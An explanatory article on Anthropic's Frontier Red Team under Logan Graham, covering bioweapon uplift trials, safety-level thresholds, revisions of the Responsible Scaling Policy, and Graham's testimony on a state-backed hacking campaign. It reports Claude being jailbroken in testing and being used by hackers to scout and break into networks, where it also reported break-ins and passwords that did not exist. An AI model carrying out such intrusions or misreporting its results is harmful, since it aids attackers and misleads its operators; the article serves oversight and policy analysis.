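# Logan Graham on how dangerous-capability findings should shape AI deployment and policy

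## Who Logan Graham is and how a test result is meant to decide a release

Logan Graham heads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Red teaming, a term from security work, means attacking your own side's system to find its weak points before an enemy does. Graham's team tests the most advanced ("frontier") models for abilities that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for signs that a model could do harm acting on its own. Much of what Graham has said in public is about what should happen when a test finds such a danger, including whether the company should hold the model back, release it with extra protections, or give it only to some customers, and whom it should tell.

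According to his CV on the US Congress's website, Graham studied economics at the University of British Columbia, won a Rhodes Scholarship, and finished a doctorate at Oxford in 2020. His thesis was on causality and interpretability in machine learning (roughly, how to work out why a system reached the decision it did). From July 2020 to July 2022 he was a special adviser to the British prime minister. He says he was lead adviser on artificial intelligence in that period, wrote the UK's National AI Strategy, and oversaw its Biosecurity Strategy. He has run the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, and in the CV he says it has 15 researchers, plus dozens of outside contractors.

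Anthropic describes the team in a job advertisement as a technical research group inside its Policy organisation, so the people who run the tests work close to those who deal with governments. In a prepared statement to two House subcommittees in December 2025, Graham named the team's three areas of work as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without a person directing it. The statement is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The team mostly tests Claude, and sometimes other developers' models.

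The team runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when skilled people try hard to get it to, rather than what it usually does. The difference matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still have dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early biology project that shows the method most clearly. Over six months, staff and biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours probing a model through a private interface that lacked the public version's monitoring. They first worked out what information would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be, since doing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information strung together. The specialists learned to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its rules, and found expert-level knowledge, seldom in most areas but often in some.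 The project also produced tests that the company could repeat on later models. Anthropic judged the help to an attacker to be small but growing fast, and thought the risk could become real within two to three years.

That help is called uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Measuring it properly requires a comparison group. For example, one set of volunteers could use Claude while another uses only the internet.

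### From a score to a safeguard

A test score creates no obligation to act unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. An if-then commitment serves this purpose. It is a promise, made in advance, that if a model shows a specified ability, specified safeguards must be in place. Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), illustrates the idea with an example.

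Karnofsky is concerned that a model could stand in for the expert adviser whom a would-be terrorist lacks. He sets a level of ability, which he calls a tripwire and Anthropic calls a capability threshold. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Evaluators test how close a model is to that level. Once it reaches it, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither protection is much use alone, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. A developer who cannot manage both should not deploy the model, or even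 store it.

Anthropic had made similar promises a year earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to what models can do, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A chess program or a language model from 2018 was ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was ASL-2. It might offer some weapons-related information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4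 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures, where scaling means making models more capable.

The mechanism is easiest to see in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Its first weapons threshold is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Later versions, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), follow a rewrite that changed much of this design.

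When Anthropic trains a new model, staff first ask whether it is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. If it isn't, they can stop there. If it is, they map out the likeliest ways someone could misuse it. They test a version without refusal training, allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have, and estimate how much better the model might get before the next round of testing. Then they write a Capability Report, which has to argue that the model is safely below the threshold. If they cannot make that argument, the company has committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if nobody has shown that the model can help build a weapon.

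At that point the model moves from ASL-2 to ASL-3. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors automatically for misuse, and secures its systems against opportunistic thieves. Under ASL-3, the protections must hold against persistent attackers. Anthropic needs several layers of defence and must fix jailbreaks quickly, and red-teamers must be unable to get consistent dangerous help from the model. The weights must be well protected from criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. Staff also run a second assessment to check that the model does not need ASL-4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company may use stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If it cannot do that, it must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it cannot protect them. It must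 also pause training of any model as capable until its security is good enough.

The Capability Report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision; Graham does not. If they choose to deploy, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, before going ahead.

Version 2.2 had no such rule for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation, but set no threshold or fixed safeguards, partly because the same skills might help defenders. It suggested "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were strong in this area. This is staged release, which means giving a model to selected users before, or instead of, releasing it generally. The 2023 policy already included a form of this, under which a small group of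 vetted cancer researchers might get biological capabilities that the public would not.

### A bargain between people who disagreed about dates

The design came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano in its first policy, and Karnofsky also worked with the group that year. A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to this account, a developer should state which observations would mean it is unsafe to continue, what protections it relies on, and how it will catch early warnings. It should also be prepared to pause, and should let outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments.

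METR pitched the idea at two groups. Some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it was too early to worry and that developers had to build more advanced systems to understand the threat at all. Both groups could accept a promise to stop on evidence without giving up their forecasts. People who expect danger soon can expect a stop soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect the promise to require little beyond testing. Karnofsky called this "an appealing compromise" in his Carnegie Endowment paper.

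METR said the bargain works only if the evaluations are accurate enough. If they miss real dangers, they fail the first group, and if they keep raising false alarms, they fail the second. METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoid both faults. Karnofsky conceded that the scheme would probably never be cautious enough for some of the most worried people, since no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability. A month after publication, METR amended its page because readers feared it would seem to offer these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were possible.

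The harder objection is that some developers will promise nothing. If careful companies stop at the danger threshold and others continue, the same dangerous models may still be built, but by less careful developers. METR proposed an exception that would let a developer continue once it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it openly told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. This would require the developer to disclose the danger but would do little to reduce it, and both METR and Karnofsky concluded that voluntary promises would not be enough without regulation.

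### Why the measuring has to come early

Graham's argument starts with testing. He told the House subcommittees that his team was building "an early warning system" for advanced AI risks, which would give Anthropic time to reduce them and the rest of the world as much time as possible to prepare. When the chairman, Andy Ogles, asked him where the gaps in the country's defences lay, he answered that "it's really hard to win if we can't see the playing field". He said the easiest way to start was to keep evaluating what models can do, and he wanted both industry and government to do it. He was talking about state-backed hackers and did not mention thresholds or the RSP in that answer. But if-then commitments depend on early measurement at least as much, for reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky have explained.

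Models improve between a company's tests, so a threshold offers no protection if a model crosses it before the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore called for testing during training whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and every three months in any case. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic also designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a point a factor of six below the level that worried it.

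Suppose the alarm goes off at 1 unit of effective compute and the real danger begins at 6. In the worst case, the model is tested at just under 1 and passes. The next test comes at just under 4 and sets off the alarm while the model is still short of the danger by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic had tested only at every eightfold increase, the model could have reached nearly 8 before the next test.

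The inputs to this calculation are much less certain than the arithmetic. Nobody can tell from a test score how much more compute it would take for a model to give practical help with a weapon, so the factor of six was a target, not a measurement. By version 2.2, the three months had become six, and Anthropic still called effective compute an open research question. Models can improve a lot in six months. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Claude took less than a year to go from solving under a quarter of a public set of hacking exercises, written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of them.

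Safeguards also take time to build. Karnofsky worried that dangerous abilities could emerge rapidly while the protections against them took years, and when he wrote in 2024, reliable resistance to jailbreaks was an unsolved problem with no clear timeline for a solution. Security also requires staff. Anthropic estimated that the ASL-3 standard would need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security or related areas, and a company can't hire those people in the week between a bad test result and a launch. Developers therefore need the warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic had such a warning in March 2025, when it reported that its models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold and that it was investing more to have the safeguards ready in time.

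In the same post the company claimed that this work "helps us move faster, not slower". Graham has made a similar case for pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before customers get it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Claude this way under a voluntary agreement, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this lets Anthropic launch its models "more rapidly". This is plausible, since a company that knows a year ahead which safeguards it will need is less likely to be delayed just before release. One would also expect a company to say this to a government that wants speed. The claim holds only if the results are reassuring or the safeguards are finished. When neither is true, the policy is supposed to slow Anthropic down, which is the reason to commit to it in advance.

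Graham has since tied early testing to release. In an interview covered in Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, he said "the most important thing to do is test this early", especially before models and agents reach the real world. He added that faster progress calls for more care over safeguards and release procedures. He also wanted the whole industry to work out standards for these tests with government and to publish the results, so that people know a model is safe before it comes out. He was asking for much more than the RSP required in 2023 or 2025, since under both versions Anthropic set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had reached them.

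## Biological-weapons tests and the release of Claude in 2025

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, learned from an office chat message that senior members of the safety team were worried. Without the right safeguards, they feared, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) made the message public three months later.

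*A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, Hvylya's retelling of a later TIME investigation, describes the same days from the perspective of Graham's team. Five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they heard that a controlled trial had gone badly. They hurried back to their hotel, turned a bed on its side to make a desk, and spent hours on the results. They still couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

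Graham has said little in public about the episode. He told TIME that "it was a fun and interesting day", and gave it as an example of the problems the company faces all the time. On AI risk more broadly, he said that people who grow up in a peaceful world tend to assume a room full of adults somewhere knows how to fix things. "There is no room in the first place," he said. He did not explain in either remark what settled the question after ten days.

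### What the trial found

Anthropic described the trial in its March 2025 post on the team's progress, and gave the numbers in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests. According to Anthropic, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some were Anthropic employees and others came from a contractor, Sepal AI. The control groups had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

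The Sepal participants averaged 24 percent without Claude and 50 percent with it, and the employees averaged 27 and 57 percent. The model roughly doubled the average score in both groups (Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1 times). The company had decided beforehand that an average of 80 percent in the assisted group would point to ASL-3. Its threat analysis also suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The results were below all of these thresholds, though individual scores varied widely, and one employee working with Claude reached 91 percent.

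Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Making such a weapon takes many difficult steps, some of which are bottlenecks, and a plan can earn most of the marks while getting one essential step wrong. If a plan had ten essential steps and an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right only about a third of the time. Anthropic keeps some of its biological results confidential, so outsiders can't judge how hard the mistakes would have been to correct. A written plan also doesn't test whether its author could do the laboratory work, obtain the materials, or keep going after a failure.

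The other tests gave mixed results. On a long virology exercise, the model scored 69.7 percent. A score below 50 would have cleared the model, and one above 80 would have counted as evidence for ASL-3. It beat human experts on one set of virology questions. On another set, about weapons, it did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Deloitte's specialists questioned it for three days and found errors that would have prevented real success.

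Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for release under ASL-2. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. Under the policy in force that February, the company had to make a positive case that a model was safely below the threshold, so a team that was still unsure had not met the condition for an ordinary release. The delay is therefore some evidence that the rule affected the company's decisions.

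Anthropic's March post reported the trial but left out the delay. Graham later told Fortune, in *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025), that he knew of no other team with the explicit job of finding such risks fast "and telling the world about them". He added that his team had worked out which information was too sensitive to share. The public got the test scores, but learned only from reporters how close to launch the alarm was raised.

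### Why Claude Opus 4 got the stricter protections

After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 even if testing had not shown that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. For this round of tests, Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people from Sepal AI and another contractor, Mercor. The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, gave an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

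So Opus 4 was below the 2.8 line as well, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. The details of the measurement support that caution. Deloitte had revised its rubric since February, which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from about 2.1 to 1.53. That drop was more than twice the distance between Opus 4 and the line. The ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If those 8 to 10 people had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same score with Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of 2.86.

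The remaining evidence was mixed. Outside experts saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and some of them thought Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. It scored 0.83 on one long virology exercise and 0.72 on another, one score above the 0.80 mark and one below it. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the company's reasoning without claiming that it knew the model to be dangerous. He said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to the TIME journalist Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic reserved the right, in *Activating ASL3 protections*, to remove the protections if further study cleared the model.

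The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. They are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past all of a model's defences, because an attacker would need help over many conversations. Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who found one, and by the launch it had paid $25,000 for one and fixed the flaw. It let vetted organisations apply for exemptions so that legitimate biologists could keep working. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are so large.

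### What happens when doubt sets off the rule

In a simple if-then commitment, evidence of a dangerous ability triggers the safeguards. For Opus 4, the trigger was the lack of a convincing argument that the model didn't have the ability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when a missed danger could kill a great many people and a false alarm would use some computing power and wrongly block a few questions.

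It also means the rule's outcome depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. Once every new model passes a test, the developer learns very little from a pass. In its post on the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) called the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high.

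Laboratory experiments provide better evidence, but they are slow. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which weakens the idea that novices would be unable to do laboratory work. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger study. By February 2026 it was calling the laboratory evidence ambiguous too, and it noted that stronger models were already available by the time such studies finished. Later evidence has also been ambiguous. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that plans written with the model's help had an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the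 previous model. In a separate trial, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors. Instead, it could say only that it wasn't sure whether the threshold had been reached. That doubt was enough to make Anthropic act but did little to persuade anyone else, and the company later admitted that uncertainty made a weak case for action across the industry.

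A rule of this kind is also tolerable for a company only while it can build the required safeguards and still sell its models, as Anthropic could with the ASL-3 protections and Opus 4. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out a higher threshold that required safeguards no company could build alone, the same logic would have required it to stop.

### Who checks the company's judgement

Anthropic chose the tests, set the thresholds, and decided whether its own product had crossed them. Perrigo pointed out that no regulator checked whether Anthropic followed its policy, and that breaking it carried no outside penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation.

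In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had published. They concluded that readers could do little more than take the companies' word for most of the results, and that developers have a motive to test or report too little. The Opus 4 trial was one of their examples. If people with the internet score 25 percent, five times that is 125 percent, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100. Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable, but they doubted that it explained omissions like this one.

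Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible without proving it. The worry about motives doesn't apply well to that decision, since a company looking for an excuse could have cited the 2.53 figure and stayed at ASL-2. It applies more to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic cleared after a short delay while under pressure to launch. Anthropic was also reporting more than its competitors. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

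Outside testing is the usual answer to the objection. US and British government institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic says it used their findings when it chose the safety level. It also gives its outside testers the full biological assessment, including the parts it withholds from the public. But these arrangements are voluntary, and the testers only advise Anthropic, which makes the decision.

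METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) has since taken a closer look at part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, although that part covers AI systems automating AI research, not biology. METR's staff saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions.

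In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The arrangement with METR is a substantial answer to the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can see the evidence. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, because examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff have access because Anthropic granted it.

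### A promise that its author can rewrite

Outside access doesn't help if the company can change the standard that the outsiders are checking. Critics raised this problem as soon as Opus 4 came out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, but had now released a model under ASL-3 without publishing that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". "Quietly" is a little unfair, since the company had recorded the change in its public changelog that March, but it still dropped the promise before it had to keep it.

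About a week before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that a weapons attack was much more likely to come through a jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. That may be right, but it is still awkward for a company to relax a standard days before first having to meet it.

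The larger change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version obliged Anthropic to withdraw a model, or pause training, if it could not provide the required safeguards or an equivalent. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

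Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models. The version now in force defines these as models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress likely due to automated research. If the company has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

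This leaves out the situation in which competitors are close behind and careless. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. A biological finding like those of 2025 does not trigger either promise, because the definition of "highly capable" concerns AI research. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it expects to be good enough but does not guarantee. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it will extend the same level of protection to more uses and advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry adopt much stronger defences at that point, ones that would probably hold against well-funded and well-staffed attackers. The policy no longer includes the instruction to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the company can't show otherwise.

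Anthropic's main reason was that one company stopping alone could make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It added that the ambiguous test results had made it harder to argue publicly for caution, and that Washington had turned from regulation towards competitiveness. It also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the top level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said it preferred to be open about the problem. Kaplan told TIME, as quoted by The Next Web, that the company saw little sense in "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". A spokeswoman said the change was unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, according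 to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026).

TBPN Digest called the rewrite a reversal of the company's founding stance. The Next Web objected that Anthropic now promises only to match its competitors' safety efforts. That is too simple, because Anthropic promises more than matching when it has a clear lead, and makes no promise to delay when careless competitors are close behind. But the worry behind both criticisms is sound, because an if-then commitment was supposed to hold under commercial pressure and this one weakens when that pressure is greatest. The old footnote, like the last-resort exception in METR's 2023 proposal, allowed for that only as a departure from the rule, while the new RSP comes close to making it the rule.

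Graham does not appear to have commented publicly on the policy rewrite. His call on Fox Business in summer 2026 for industry-wide testing standards is consistent with both the old and new policies, so it doesn't show whether he favoured dropping the promise to stop.

### What the policy requires now

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February 2026, and in November its log still listed version 3.4, dated 8 July, as the latest. The company must explain itself publicly instead of following a fixed response to each threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering its released models and some internal ones. The report must present the evidence and safeguards, state whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The second report appeared in August 2026. If Anthropic releases a significantly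 more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide, but they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a major part of their case is that the industry's risk is already high and Anthropic adds comparatively little to it. The report must then also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

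Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and publish their own findings. A separate outside check about once a year covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. If the 2025 biology results recurred, Anthropic would have to include them in a Risk Report, but no outsider would have to review it unless the Trust asked.

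## The 2025 espionage campaign and what Graham asked Congress to do

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' networks. This was a real attack, whereas that year's biology results came from tests on volunteers. Graham described the case to the two House subcommittees on 17 December.

Anthropic published a report on the campaign in November, and three Republican chairmen asked the company to testify soon afterwards. They wanted to understand what a hostile state could now do with commercially available American AI, "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

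According to the hearing record of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, including foreign governments and global companies. People chose the targets. Claude then scouted the networks and looked for weaknesses, and in a handful of cases it got in, extracted information and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, roughly what a team of ten would do under one human manager. The company noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It had "high confidence" about who was responsible, partly because the operators kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays.

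Graham also described the campaign's limits. Claude often made things up, such as passwords that did not work or break-ins that had not happened, so the operators had to check its results. A person still had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what data to take. Claude used only techniques that security professionals already knew.

Those limits affect what readers can conclude from the headline figure. Software could do 90 of an operation's 100 steps, and the attack would still depend heavily on people if their 10 steps included choosing the victims and approving each break-in. Graham did not explain how Anthropic had counted. When the report came out, some outside security researchers doubted the figure and complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the traces defenders use to recognise an attack. Graham told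 the House that the company had given indicators to its partners, including rival AI developers. That would have helped the partners, but it did not let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified beside Graham, agreed that the attack may not have involved new methods. He thought the important change was that AI had coordinated a whole attack, because this reduces the time, money and skill an attacker needs. His point would hold even if AI actually did well under 80 percent of the work.

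Graham called the campaign "one data point on a trendline". His team had followed models' hacking skills since late 2022. Two years before the hearing, models failed most basic tasks, and by 2025 they were beating people in some competitions. But the RSP then in force had no capability threshold for hacking, so no if-then commitment specified what Anthropic had to do next. The company improved its detection systems, and Graham brought Congress a list of requests.

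### What he asked for

Graham asked Congress to make CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests Claude before release, permanent by law. He argued that the government knows things a company doesn't, because intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy understand how an adversary would exploit a model, and much of the relevant information about hacking is too sensitive to share widely. In a later written answer, he also asked Congress to give CAISI enough money to develop new tests as models change. He called Anthropic's voluntary agreement with the centre "a replicable model".

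Besides government testing, Graham wanted developers to publish more. Anthropic had proposed a transparency framework in July 2025 that would have the largest developers disclose how they assess and reduce national-security risks, how they test, and what they find. Graham called this "light-touch guardrails". Publication would set a baseline that the public could hold companies to, without a regulator approving each model. But readers would mostly have to take the companies' word for the results, as Ho and Berg found with the biology reports. Government testing would partly make up for this weakness, which is a good reason to ask for both.

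The third request was for better channels for sharing threat intelligence. If one developer sees an attack, it can pass the indicators to the government and to its competitors, who can then look for the same traces in their own systems. Graham wanted Congress to set up formal channels like those that already serve critical infrastructure. The government would also use them to tell industry which systems most need protection. Graham's answers to questions showed how limited the existing links were, at least from his position. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one. He also did not know what the department could see of incidents like this.

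Some channels did exist. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic. In June 2026 he told one of the same subcommittees that leading developers had agreements with individual agencies, and that the forum ran an exchange among its six members (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export rules, which suggests part of the problem is legal doubt about what competitors may tell each other.

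Graham's request about defenders was mostly for industry. A model that can help attackers find flaws can also help owners find them, so he wanted companies to build models useful for defence and get them to the people who protect networks. Anthropic had already placed Claude with many of the largest cybersecurity firms and released a tool that checks code for weaknesses. The government could help by identifying the infrastructure to protect and removing barriers to using such tools. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Coates cited a 2025 Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 32 days to fix weaknesses in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of known flaws in a median of five days.

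Finally, Graham wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. He based this partly on the espionage case. He said the hackers used an American model because it was among the best available, which let Anthropic detect them and alert the government. He wrote that "we simply won't see the attacks coming" if Chinese developers get enough chips to train an equally good model, because the next group could then use one that no American company monitors.

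This was the most politically awkward request, because President Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and two Democrats on the panel attacked the decision. Graham told one of them that he worried about Chinese laboratories getting similar amounts of computing power. He did not criticise the president, and he praised the administration's other work on AI.

The argument is sound, but chips are only one route to a strong model. Meserole warned in June about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's outputs and gains much of the better model's ability without its safeguards. Controls also have to work in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, and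 that he said he had been unaware of any diversion.

Graham's ranking of these requests varied. In his opening statement he listed three things to do immediately: test models, share threat intelligence and equip defenders. He called the American lead in computing power "equally critical", but left it off the numbered list. After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw asked him in writing how to keep AI secure as quantum computing changes the hardware. Graham again gave three recommendations, but replaced equipping defenders with export controls, which he called "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

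Walkinshaw's question probably explains most of the difference. It was about hardware, and Graham replied with what Congress should do. Congress can restrict chip exports directly. In December, Graham had mainly asked industry to invest in defenders. He also said all three recommendations came from his testimony, so he does not seem to have thought he was changing his position.

### Who would decide about a release

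CAISI would test models and developers would publish their own findings, but nothing on either list would let the government stop a company from releasing a model. Graham neither asked for nor opposed a power to block releases, and the arrangement he recommended copying was voluntary.

Two months after the hearing, Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP made this omission harder to defend. The company now recommended that the industry go far beyond disclosure, but it no longer promised to stop alone while careless competitors were close behind. Better information will not change that, so somebody with authority over all the companies would have to. By July 2026, Graham himself was calling for industry-wide testing standards, though standards do not necessarily come with the power to enforce them.

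The first major bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, stayed fairly close to the December 2025 approach. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that varied with the size of the developer, including publishing information about each model, keeping a plan for managing risk, and reporting serious incidents. The bill also required independent audits, which Graham had not mentioned.

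By December the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

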